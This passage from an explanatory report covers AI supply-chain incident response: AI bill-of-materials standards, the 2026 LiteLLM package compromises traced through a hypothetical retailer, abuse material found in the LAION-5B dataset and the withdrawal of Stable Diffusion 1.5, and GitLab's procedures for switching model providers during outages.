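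These figures probably overstate the tool's performance, because the team rated its own output and had added training logs to the projects, which many real projects lack. On the other hand, the tool used a small language model that runs on a company's own computers, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes. The lesson is to copy hashes, versions and parents from logs and files, and to have a person check any sentence a language model wrote.

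Third-party models are harder to document. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports a 2024 trial at a large multinational software company, in which staff could automatically fill in 40% of the fields for these models using web pages and sites such as Hugging Face. *ES-Trace* (2026) notes that generators commonly take their information from model cards, so improving a generator would not supply details that the publisher left out.

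Ordinary SBOM tools have had years longer to mature, but most of the studies that *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reviews still report inaccurate output. In one comparison, all four tools gave little or no information about suppliers.

### Why producers and buyers have been slow

Friedman and Leiserson wrote their June 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, so he knows how that effort spread and has a reason to want this one to succeed.

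The G7 minimum elements describe a gap between general policy aims and technical formats. Governments say that AI supply chains should be transparent, and SPDX and CycloneDX provide places for the data, but nobody has settled which fields every record must contain. Producers therefore risk doing too little, or spending money on data that hardly anyone will use. Toolmakers do not know what to build. Buyers cannot write a clear requirement into a contract, and without one producers have little reason to start.

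They think the G7 list does not solve this. They count 48 elements in it, two fewer than the published text contains, and object that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum. Some elements, such as security controls, are so open-ended that two companies would fill them in differently. They also say the agencies drew up the list without the broad public participation that won industry support for SBOMs. The agencies describe agreement among government experts, which is consistent with that complaint.

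Their own suggested starting list has 21 fields, all about models and datasets. It gives model lineage its own field, which would help a responder more than a phrase inside a description. They want industry, government and researchers to agree on the final list, and they propose wording for a law that would allow 540 days to write it and another 180 days to bring it into government contracts. If both deadlines were met, the first contracts would require AI BOMs about two years after the law passed.

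In the meantime, they suggest that buyers require suppliers to keep an internal record of their components and to assess quickly whether a new risk affects them. The payment card industry already requires companies that handle card data to keep an inventory of software components. They admit that under their suggestion, the customer has to take the supplier's word that the record exists and is good enough. During an incident, a retailer without its own copy also has to wait for the supplier to respond, along with every other customer, instead of searching the record immediately.

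The memo contains no figures on how many companies produce AI BOMs or ask for them. Its evidence is the history of SBOMs and the writers' contacts, including more than one large contractor that claims to use AI BOMs internally. Their explanation fits the poor state of public records, but so does the simpler explanation that documentation takes time and publishers who give models away get little in return.

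### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Companies that build the largest commercial models often treat the models' training data and lineage as trade secrets. Competitors could learn from this information, and a list of datasets might also attract lawsuits from copyright holders. The fields that matter most for tracing bad data will therefore often be empty for the most widely used models.

Friedman and Leiserson reply that the record should keep the fields and mark the information as missing, because a visible gap puts some pressure on the supplier. Buyers can also ask narrower questions. A European company worried about privacy might accept a certificate or an outside assessor's report that the data meets its requirements, without seeing the list. In an incident, customers could ask whether the provider trained on the forum posts, and the provider could answer yes or no. That protects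 the secret, but the provider can answer quickly only if it keeps a good internal record, and customers have little means of checking the answer.

An AI BOM could also help an attacker. Someone who reads that a shop's assistant runs a particular version of a public model can download the same model and practise attacking it. The usual reply in the debate over SBOMs is that attackers can often identify components by probing, so secrecy hurts defenders more than attackers. This argument is fairly convincing for libraries and public models, but less so for some of the G7 elements, because an outsider would find it harder to discover which content filter a company uses or every service to which it sends data.

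The guidance doesn't require a producer to publish its AI BOM, and a company can share different parts with different people. The retailer's supplier could give customers the list of models, datasets and libraries under a confidentiality agreement, and keep the details of filters and connections for its own responders. Those responders also need a copy stored outside the network that the AI BOM describes, because an intruder in that network could read or change a copy kept there, or lock them out of it.

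## Tracing a compromised AI software package

An ordinary software library can harm an AI system as much as poisoned data can, and a malicious version may be offline before most of its users hear about it. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free Python package for calling models from many providers through one interface. Programs that use it usually hold the providers' API keys and often other passwords.

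### The March 2026 attack

LiteLLM's developers release it through the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programmers download packages. Their build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without specifying a fixed version. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they believe a compromised copy of Trivy ran in this system and could read the credentials for publishing releases.

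The attackers used those credentials on 24 March. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* dates version 1.82.7 to 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 to 10:52. Both versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. FutureSearch found that 1.82.7 did this only in programs that used LiteLLM as a gateway for requests, whereas installing 1.82.8 was enough. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, does not make this distinction, so it is safer to assume that installing either version was enough.

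FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, noticed the attack because a bug in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until an engineer's machine crashed. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a plugin in the engineer's code editor had installed LiteLLM without the engineer asking for it.

The warning did not reach everyone quickly. FutureSearch reported that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the problem on LiteLLM's GitHub page, and that someone using the owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned". LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, reported that people at one point directed each other to a thread on another website. OSV published its entry at 16:15, more than five hours after the first upload, so companies whose scanners relied on that database could not have received an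 alert from them before then.

### How long the versions were available

Accounts of the exposure window differ widely. LiteLLM's maintainers put it at about 40 minutes in their *Security Update*, FutureSearch at 46 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) at about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which stops people installing a package. This is the best figure because PyPI's staff imposed the quarantine. They also date the first user report to 79 minutes after the upload, when, by FutureSearch's account, the quarantine was already in place.

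PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and FutureSearch counted 46,996 over a shorter period. Neither figure is a count of victims, because one company's build system may download the same package dozens of times a day. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack took whatever version was newest.

In August, the security firm Hudson Rock gave a better idea of how many organisations were affected when it analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the firm linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. A company whose domain appears in the data may not have run LiteLLM itself, since it could be a customer or contractor of a company that did.

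The maintainers told users to check their computers, build systems and deployment logs for either compromised version, look for a file that 1.82.8 left behind, and search network records for traffic to two web addresses. They told anyone who found either version to replace every credential on the affected machine.

### Following the package through one organisation

Suppose the furniture retailer hears about the attack on the morning of 26 March. The responder has to reconstruct what happened in the retailer's systems two days earlier, as shown in the table.

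| Place | How LiteLLM got there | 24 March (UTC) | Version | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website assistant | Chosen by its developers, fixed at 1.82.6 | Rebuilt at 11:10 | 1.82.6 | No |
| Catalogue writer | Chosen by its developers, any version from 1.80 up | Rebuilt at 11:40 | 1.82.8 | Yes |
| Complaints inbox | Through an AI framework | Not rebuilt since 20 March | 1.82.3 | No |
| Test job for photo search | Through the same framework | Ran at 12:50 | 1.82.8 | Yes |
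| A developer's laptop | Through a code editor plugin | Editor opened at 12:05 | 1.82.8 | Yes |

**Systems that include the package directly.** The responder searches the SBOMs for LiteLLM and finds the website assistant and the catalogue writer. This takes seconds if the files are in one place. Searching the retailer's AI BOMs would work equally well, because they also list software libraries. The model and dataset entries that distinguish an AI BOM from an SBOM don't help here, because LiteLLM is neither.

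**Systems that include it through another package.** The complaints inbox and photo search contain LiteLLM only because their developers installed a framework that needs it. The responder can find these systems if the SBOMs list packages installed by other packages. An SBOM that lists only the packages the developers chose will show the framework but not LiteLLM. This route matters because FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) would have accepted a malicious version. Most of the 2,054 specified only a minimum version. FutureSearch did not count packages that depend on LiteLLM indirectly.

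The laptop does not appear in any SBOM because nobody writes one for a developer's editor. The responder has to find it by scanning devices or asking the developers.

**Places that had a malicious version.** The SBOMs identified four systems, but two of them did not install anything harmful. The responder needs the build and deployment logs to learn what each one installed and when. The website assistant kept 1.82.6 through its rebuild, the complaints inbox did not change that day, and the catalogue writer installed 1.82.8. The logs also show the test job, which the responder would miss by checking only released versions of photo search. The laptop has no deployment log, so its owner has to search the files that Python keeps from earlier installations.

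An SBOM contains no passwords or keys, so the responder uses the inventory to find which ones the compromised package could have reached. This works only if the inventory lists the accounts and keys each system uses, as Saul recommends. The catalogue writer had a key to the provider's model and a password for the product database. The test job had a cloud key that could publish new versions of the retailer's software, which would be far more useful to a thief. The data-flow entry in a system's AI BOM would also suggest which companies might have issued keys to that system.

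The inventory entry may still omit some exposed credentials, because the malicious code took whatever it could find on the machine, including credentials that LiteLLM never used. OSV reports that it also tried to fetch passwords from a cloud service that stores them, so the list has to include what the machine's account could access as well as what was on its disk. The laptop will probably take the longest of the three exposed places to check, because only its owner knows what was on it.

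Replacing the provider's key can also interrupt a system that was never exposed. If the website assistant shares a key with the catalogue writer, it will stop answering customers as soon as someone revokes that key. The responder should give both systems a new key before revoking the old one, and can do so quickly only if the inventory shows which systems use the old one.

### Why the time matters as much as the version

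The retailer rebuilt the catalogue writer again on 25 March. By then PyPI had removed the malicious versions, so the build installed 1.82.6. A responder who checks the program or its latest SBOM on 26 March finds a safe version, but the attackers have had the database password for two days. The responder can discover this only from the log of the 11:40 build or a saved SBOM for that build.

The length of the window determines which builds the responder examines. If the retailer relied on the maintainers' 40-minute window, it would stop at 11:19 and clear all three exposed places. The maintainers also published two user-contributed scripts that search a company's build records for the malicious versions. By default, these check only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44, so they would miss the test job by six minutes. PyPI imposed its quarantine at about 13:11. The safest end point is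 16:00, by which time the maintainers and PyPI had deleted the malicious versions. The maintainers advise treating any installation up to then as possibly affected.

The same scripts also skip a job without warning if its build log has expired or the person running the script has no permission to read it. They can therefore print "No matches found" without having read any logs. The retailer should list the jobs it could not check and treat them as exposed until it learns otherwise.

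Searching by time can miss later installs, because many companies keep local copies of packages to speed up their builds. A copy made at 11:40 can be installed again weeks after PyPI deleted the original. The retailer should therefore search for the two version numbers from 24 March onwards and delete stored copies before anyone rebuilds.

### Packages that arrive after the list is made

Developers usually generate an SBOM when they build a program. The list can be accurate at that moment and wrong an hour later, for three reasons:

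- Some programs install packages each time they start. If the retailer had listed the catalogue writer's packages at 09:00 and restarted it at 11:40, the list would show 1.82.6 while the program ran 1.82.8.
- A tool may generate the list from the developers' stated requirements. "LiteLLM, 1.80 or later" is a correct entry, but it does not identify the version that a particular machine installed.
- Plugins and agents can add packages while they work. FutureSearch's engineer met LiteLLM this way, and an agent that writes code may install whatever the code needs.

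The retailer can generate the list from the finished program, with all its packages installed, and then prevent the program from installing more. A nightly scan of running machines catches most exceptions, but it would have missed the test job, which ran on a temporary machine that was gone by evening.

A lock file prevents much of the problem. It records the exact version and hash of every package, so each build installs the same files. PyPI's staff stress that a list of versions without hashes is not enough. They also recommend a waiting period, during which a company's computers refuse any package published in, say, the last three days. Either measure would have protected the catalogue writer. Waiting can also delay urgent security fixes, so these need a quicker route.

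### A second attack in October

LiteLLM's maintainers tightened their release process after March, but attackers got through it seven months later. LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the source code published for that version was clean, so an SBOM made from it would not have matched the program people installed.

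This time the compromise also affected the official container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. These had been safe in March. Help Net Security reports that for about two and a half hours several labels, including "latest", pointed to a malicious image. A deployment log needs to record the image's hash, because "latest" alone wouldn't show whether the image was the safe one from before 11:46 or the unsafe one that replaced it.

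*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone had put in a public code repository in May. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), LiteLLM's staff spotted the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked that one. An attacker used it on 10 October. The retailer's responder should therefore close a credential's entry only after trying the old key and seeing it fail.

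### Whether SBOMs shorten the response

An organisation with SBOMs would probably respond sooner, but the LiteLLM case does not show this, because PyPI and FutureSearch counted downloads and dependent packages rather than the days each user organisation took to respond. Schneier on Security's *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026) lists SBOMs among the "really boring things" needed to protect such libraries, but this is expert opinion.

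The 2021 flaw in Log4j, a logging library used in a vast number of Java programs, provided some less rigorous evidence. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2022 that the organisations that responded best already understood where they used Log4j. It also reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board relied on what organisations told it and did not run a timed comparison. Organisations that knew where they used Log4j probably also had more staff and better processes, so it is hard to say how much the knowledge itself helped.

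The Log4j case may also make SBOMs seem more useful than they are for attacks like the one on LiteLLM. The Log4j flaw had been in the library for years, and any program with an old version remained vulnerable until someone updated it, so a current list of components was close to what responders needed. After the LiteLLM attack, a current list could show no compromised package even at a company whose keys had been stolen.

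An SBOM also shortens only part of the response. Suppose finding every system that contains LiteLLM would take the retailer two days without SBOMs and an hour with them. If checking logs and replacing credentials takes three days either way, the response falls from five days to about three.

Attackers may need much less time than that. Help Net Security reported that in October, researchers saw attackers begin testing stolen Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after taking them, to find out which AI models the keys could reach. A responder who finds the test job's 12:50 log entry should therefore immediately replace the key that can publish the retailer's software, before working through the remaining systems.

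## Abuse material in the LAION-5B dataset

In December 2023, a researcher reported that LAION-5B, one of the largest public datasets for training image generators, contained links to child sexual abuse material. Many developers had trained models on the illegal images, and deleting the images would not change those models. Companies that installed a malicious version of LiteLLM had a simpler fix, because they could remove it and replace the stolen keys.

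### A dataset of links

LAION is a German non-profit that makes free datasets for machine learning. To build LAION-5B, it collected the addresses of images, along with the short descriptions that web authors attach to them, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software discarded pairs whose description did not fit the image. LAION published the remaining list, with more than 5.8 billion entries, in 2022. Each entry holds an image's address, its caption and some technical details, but not the image. Anyone who wanted to train a model had to download the pictures from the original websites. Developers used parts of the list to train Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that people can run on their own computers.

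LAION filtered the list before releasing it, using software and keywords it had chosen. Its lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that there was no guarantee the filters had caught everything, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

### How the Stanford check worked

David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began examining the dataset in September 2023 after a tip from another researcher. Viewing child abuse images is a crime in the United States, so he used hash matching. When a child-protection body confirms that an image shows abuse, it computes a hash of the image and adds the hash to a list. Other organisations can compare hashes of their own files with the list without anyone opening a picture.

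Unlike ordinary hashes, perceptual hashes stay similar when two images look alike, so they can still match a copy that someone has resized. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, uses perceptual hashes. Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, interviewed Thiel about the work, which went roughly as follows:

1. The team sent image addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched each image and compared it with known abuse images. The team did not download or view any of them.
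2. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully look at them. They set aside false matches and images they could not classify.
3. Software from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, flagged possible abuse images that were on no list, and the Canadian centre checked those too.
4. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the US, gave the team a list of ordinary hashes to compare with those already in the dataset.

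The study covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). That is about half of one per cent of LAION-5B. Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted five requests a second by default, and at that rate scanning the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years.

### What the counts mean

Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 are unconfirmed but not necessarily harmless. LAION describes the 1,008 as links that still worked in December 2023, so some of the rest had probably gone dead before anyone could check them.

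News reports and Stanford's announcement gave several other numbers, which mostly count different things. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* reported "over 1,000" images, and Jones (2023) gave a similar figure in *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children*. The Stanford Internet Observatory's announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, mentioned only "hundreds".

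| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Hundreds | Images that were already known to child-protection bodies |
| 1,008, or "more than 1,000" | Entries that an outside body confirmed |
| 3,226, or "more than 3,000" | All suspected entries, confirmed or not |
| Thousands | Illegal images that someone who downloaded the full set in late 2023 would probably hold |
| 2,236 | Links that LAION removed in 2024 |

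The number of entries also differs from the number of images, because some images appeared in the dataset more than once. 404 Media gives the figures 3,226 and 1,008, but in the same article it writes that the researchers identified at least 2,000 entries and confirmed them with third parties. The mismatch may come from different drafts, since 404 Media saw the study before publication and Stanford's library lists changes to it on five dates between 21 December 2023 and 23 April 2024.

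All the counts are small relative to the size of the dataset, with confirmed entries making up about one in 5.8 million. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) calls his count of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) a significant underestimate, because the lists of known images are incomplete and about 30% of the links his team checked were already dead. He told Hendrix that the true number was probably 30 to 50% higher, and that his "gut feeling" was two to five times higher.

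### Withdrawal and the cleaned version

The researchers reported the addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian centre, which could try to get the images taken down. On 19 December, the day before Stanford published the study, LAION withdrew LAION-5B and an older dataset, LAION-400M. LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European data protection law required immediate deletion of the abuse material. It also urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

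LAION complained that it had learned of the study from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had been working on it for months. Security researchers usually warn a maintainer before publishing so that a fix can be ready. Thiel confirmed he had not contacted LAION and said he did not intend the study as a "gotcha". An earlier warning might have let LAION prepare the withdrawal, but LAION could not have recalled the copies other people already held.

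LAION had hoped to bring its datasets back in the second half of January 2024, but it released Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed, on 30 August (LAION, 2024). Much of the delay probably came from matching the data against lists that LAION received between February and April.

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
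| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches total 2,861, which is 625 more than the number of links removed. LAION does not explain the difference, but the same link could easily match two lists.

LAION had computed a hash for each image in early 2023, after researchers showed that an attacker could plant false images in a dataset of links by taking over the web addresses. A year later, it could use these hashes to compare its entire dataset with the lists without visiting any links.

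Thiel had warned that if LAION published a new version with only the illegal links removed, the change would reveal which links were illegal. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries in the same release so that the illegal links could not be picked out. Holders of old copies can clean them by deleting every entry missing from the new version, without learning which ones were illegal. LAION also removed links to children's photos that Human Rights Watch had reported as revealing private information, although these were not abuse images.

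LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims that the dataset had many thousands of such links. It estimates that about 1,228 of the links were dead by the time Stanford published. The bound covers only exact copies of images that were on one of the three lists by July 2024. The table suggests that even long lists can miss many images. Without Stanford's 3,114 hashes, LAION would have found at most 1,147 links, about half of those it removed, even though the two child-protection bodies had supplied more than 16 million hashes. Thiel's guess also covered images that nobody had yet listed, so LAION may be right about the known images and Thiel about the total.

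### The models already trained

Cleaning the dataset did not change the Stable Diffusion models already trained on it. Training adjusts a model's weights slightly for each image, and the developer cannot later isolate and delete one image's contribution. Thiel writes that the abuse images do not necessarily change a model's output drastically, since a model can combine what it learned from lawful images. But he thinks they probably have some influence, and that repeated copies reinforce the likeness of particular victims.

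The developer can retrain the model on clean data, withdraw it, or add filters. Filters work best when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because someone who has downloaded the weights can usually run the model without them.

Stanford recommended withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 and models built on it, unless safety measures had been added. Thiel advised legitimate platforms to stop offering the older versions for download, and advised anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have an intermediary clean it (Fortune, 2023). At the end of December 2023, Thiel told Hendrix that he knew of no platform that had removed a model in response.

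Stability AI, which funded the development of Stable Diffusion, told The Register that its partner Runway had released version 1.5 and that Stability AI had disagreed with the decision. It said it had trained its own models on a filtered part of LAION-5B, but would not say whether that part had contained abuse images.

Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, a day before LAION released the cleaned dataset and more than eight months after the study. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company a few days earlier why the model was still public. Runway did not say whether his question or Stanford's findings had influenced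 the decision.

Some users learned of the removal from one another. In a post titled *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, the Hugging Face user muhammad-mujtaba-ai told others to use something else. A program that fetched the model from Runway's page at startup would have stopped working, so an organisation that relied on it needed a fallback.

The removal also had little effect on the model's availability because other people had copies and uploaded them again. In November 2025, Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads for one of these copies. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models derived from version 1.5. Runway had no control over those models, and nobody had a full list of them.

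### What the provenance records could show

Thiel told Hendrix that he could analyze LAION-5B only because the developers had been open about their training data, but that he expected people to blame open models for the problem. He suspects that closed models have similar problems to varying degrees. Companies that keep their datasets secret escape this kind of scrutiny, so a developer that publishes its training data takes a risk that those companies avoid.

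The dataset also listed the web address of each image, so investigators could give the authorities the address of every match. The authorities could then ask the host to remove the image.

"Trained on LAION-5B" is a weak record of what went into a model. Suppose two developers each try to download images from the same million links in the dataset. The first does so soon after the list is published and gets 900,000 images. The second does so in late 2023, when 30% of the links are dead, and gets 700,000. An illegal image that disappeared between the two downloads would be in the first model's training data but not the second's. Some sites may also have put a different picture at the same address. An AI BOM entry that names only LAION-5B would not distinguish the two models.

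Each further detail that the developers recorded would have helped.

| What the developer recorded | What someone could establish later |
|---|---|
| The dataset's name | The model may have trained on any of 5.8 billion images |
| The subset and the filters | Which entries the developer meant to use |
| The date and result of each download | Which images arrived and which links were dead |
| A hash of each image that arrived | Whether any image is on a list, including lists made years afterwards |
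| The models trained on each download | Which models to retrain or withdraw |

Image hashes are probably the most useful records to keep for the space they take. Child-protection bodies keep adding images to their lists, so a dataset that passes a check today may fail it next year. A developer who kept the hashes can repeat the check even after deleting the images. An MD5 hash takes 16 bytes, so hashes for all of LAION-5B would need about 93 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Perceptual hashes take more space but would also catch altered copies.

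Google's experience shows how useful the last row of the table can be. 404 Media had reported that Google trained its Imagen image generator on LAION data. On the day the study came out, Google replied that only the first research version had used LAION-400M, that it had never released that version, and that no later version had used any LAION dataset. Outsiders cannot check these claims, but Google could give a specific answer within hours because it knew which model had used which dataset.

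### Why the law limits who may look

Most countries ban possession of child sexual abuse material because each further copy or viewing can harm the victim again. The bans allow little research. In the US, most universities and companies may not view the material even to confirm that a match is correct. Some organisations have special arrangements, according to 404 Media. The Canadian centre can work under exceptions in Canadian law. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation has an agreement with prosecutors that lets it download and hold the images. Two researchers at Purdue University have law enforcement status from the local authorities and work in a secured police facility.

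It was less clear how the law applied to a dataset. LAION distributed links rather than images, and 404 Media found no settled answer on whether such links were illegal. People who downloaded the images were probably at more legal risk, but Thiel said lawmakers had not considered a case of a thousand illegal images among nearly six billion. American online services must report apparent abuse material to NCMEC when they become aware of it but have no duty to search for it, and Marcus Rogers of Purdue told 404 Media that companies "just don't want to know".

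The law also restricts testing of the finished model. Developers normally test whether a model can produce something harmful by asking it to, but if the model produced abuse material, the test itself would create illegal content. In Britain, this kept developers from testing their safeguards. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let "authorised testers" from technology companies and child-protection charities run these tests. DIGIT reported that the testers would be able to examine a model before its release.

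The government had proposed the amendment to a wider bill, which became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. The Act also makes it an offence to deal in AI models optimised to create abuse images, but in August the official text still marked the section on image generators as not yet in force. A developer who wants to use the testing power should first confirm with a lawyer that the power is in force and that they have authorisation. The power would not help a company in a country without such a law.

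### Later finds

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported a similar discovery in NudeNet, a dataset that researchers use to train nudity detectors. According to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, it contained more than 700,000 images, of which more than 120 showed identified or known victims. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset. Some developers may therefore have used illegal images to train filters meant to block such material.

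The largest find came from Amazon, which reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images to NCMEC in 2025, all from data it had gathered to train AI. Bloomberg revealed this in January 2026, in an article that The Star published as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, and the vast majority came from Amazon. Amazon said it had removed the images before training.

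NCMEC could not act on these reports. Amazon said the data came from outside sources and that it lacked the details an investigator would need. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tip line, said this made it impossible to trace the images or get them removed. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC when it set up the reporting channel in 2024 that the reports would lack such detail. The other companies sent only a handful of reports, but these had enough information for NCMEC to pass on to the police.

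Amazon screened its data before training and kept the abuse images out of its models, but it did not keep their addresses. LAION kept every image's address but had not checked the images against lists of known abuse material.

Amazon's reports also misled the public. The form companies use has a single box for "Generative AI", and newspapers took the reports to mean huge numbers of AI-generated abuse images. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn points out that Amazon filed about 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and that none of Amazon's concerned AI-generated images. They came from matches with lists of real victims, and many of the matched images were not abuse images because Amazon had deliberately set its matching to be over-inclusive. Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for sending unusable reports and NCMEC for a form that did not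 distinguish images in training data from images made by a model. NCMEC replied that it was updating its systems but that a better form would not help if companies chose not to give details. It had learned about the false matches only a week earlier.

Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they also scan their training data and have reported suspected material. Meta and Anthropic said that they scan too. Anthropic said it had not reported any such material from its training data, and Meta did not say whether it had found any. The scans may differ in how much data they cover and how closely an image must match. Outsiders cannot compare them, so they cannot tell whether a company that reports nothing has cleaner data or a weaker scan.

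### What a developer can prepare

Developers who train models on images from the web should expect to find this material. A data scientist at Thorn told Bloomberg that anyone who collects enough of the internet will get some. Four preparations would have made the LAION-5B incident easier to handle:

- **Screening before training.** The developer compares each image with the lists of a child-protection body, using perceptual as well as ordinary hashes, and removes the matches before a model trains on them. This requires an agreement with the body, because it does not give its lists to everyone. LAION now recommends such partnerships to anyone who builds a dataset from the web. The developer should also repeat the check when the lists grow.
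- **A reporting route.** A named person receives warnings from outside and knows which authority to tell. In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious LAION-5B entry on Hugging Face, and one of LAION's engineers replied seven months later. Thiel's report asked Hugging Face to provide better ways of reporting and removing such links, according to PBS, and the company said that it was already working with regulators and child-safety groups. Each report to the authorities should include the image's address, the date of the download and the hash that matched.
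- **A register of derived datasets and models.** It lists every subset, every model trained on one, and every organisation that received a copy, with a contact address. No register can include people who downloaded a public file anonymously. A developer can reduce that gap by asking for a name and affiliation before each download, as LAION now does for Re-LAION-5B, although this also puts off some honest users.
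- **A withdrawal decision rule.** It sets out in advance which finding stops distribution, who decides and how quickly.

Amazon's experience suggests screening with two settings. A loose setting works for removing images, because losing a harmless picture barely affects a dataset of billions. Reports need a stricter setting, because each false match takes up the time of people who are looking for children in danger.

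The withdrawal rule is the hardest to write. If one confirmed image were enough to withdraw a model permanently, few models trained on web images would pass, and developers would have a reason not to check honestly. If the rule instead required proof that the images had changed the model's behaviour, it might never apply, because the developer usually can't lawfully run the test. A workable rule has to rely on facts the developer can establish, such as how many images matched, whether the model trained on explicit pictures at all, and whether the public can download the model.

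A dataset's developer could stop distributing it on the day of the first confirmed match and restore it after cleaning, much as LAION did. If a developer runs a model itself, tighter filters might be enough while it trains a replacement. A downloadable model trained on explicit pictures should come down at once, because people download more copies each day and nobody can recall them. Under such a rule, Runway would have had to decide about version 1.5 in December 2023 instead of August 2024. Thousands of derived models would still have been in circulation, but other developers would have had eight fewer months to download the model from Runway's page and build new ones.

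## How GitLab switches its AI features to another model

Runway could stop offering Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it had no control over the copies people already had. A company that runs AI features on its own service can change how it handles new requests, if it has already built a way to do so. GitLab, whose software programmers use to store, review and release code, publishes its instructions for switching models. They cover its AI features, called GitLab Duo, which include a chat assistant, code generation (writing a block of code from a description) and code completion (finishing a line as the programmer types). A program called the AI Gateway selects among models from outside providers such as Anthropic.

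Outages showed GitLab that it needed written instructions for switching providers. On 8 August 2024 Anthropic reported errors at 06:15 UTC, but GitLab didn't open its own incident until 14:36, according to GitLab's *2024-08-08* (2024). When chat failed again that November, two employees looked for written steps for changing provider. They switched quickly, but only through "a little bit of tribal knowledge", according to GitLab's *[Corrective Action] Document provider failover strategy for Anthropic-on-Vertex to Anthropic*.

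### The flag, the list and the override

An engineer moves code generation to the backup provider by typing one command in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service:

```
/chatops gitlab run feature set incident_fail_over_generation_provider true
```

The command turns on a feature flag that determines which provider receives the requests. Once the usual provider recovers, the engineer types the same command with "false" at the end. GitLab wrote these steps for product and support engineers, so people who don't run the servers can follow them. Only staff with permission can use the chat bot. According to GitLab's *Use ChatOps to enable and disable feature flags*, the bot logs who changed which flag and when, and the change also appears on the monitoring graphs.

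To check that the switch worked, the engineer searches the logs for the prompt version in use and opens the matching file, which lists the model and provider. For code completion, a graph shows the number of requests by model.

The other features depend on a default model list, a file inside the AI Gateway program. Changing the list normally takes a reviewed code change and a full release, which GitLab's *AI Gateway* puts at 30 to 60 minutes. GitLab's *failover runbook for code completion* sets a target of switching models by hand within 30 minutes, which a slow release would miss.

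GitLab has since added a setting that overrides the list. The engineer enters the affected features and their new models in Vault, a store for passwords and other secrets. Any feature the engineer leaves out keeps its usual model. The setting takes effect only after the engineer reruns the latest deployment job, although GitLab calls it a run-time override. The procedure takes about two to five minutes. If the engineer reruns an older job by mistake, GitLab may lose recent security fixes.

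| | Failover flag | Override setting | Default model list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Provider for code generation | Models for the features entered | Models for any feature |
| How | Chat command | New setting, then a rerun of the latest deployment | Code change and full release |
| GitLab's estimate of the time | None given | 2–5 minutes | 30–60 minutes |
| Who can do it | Staff with chat bot permission | Staff with access to Vault and the deployment page | Staff who can approve and release code |
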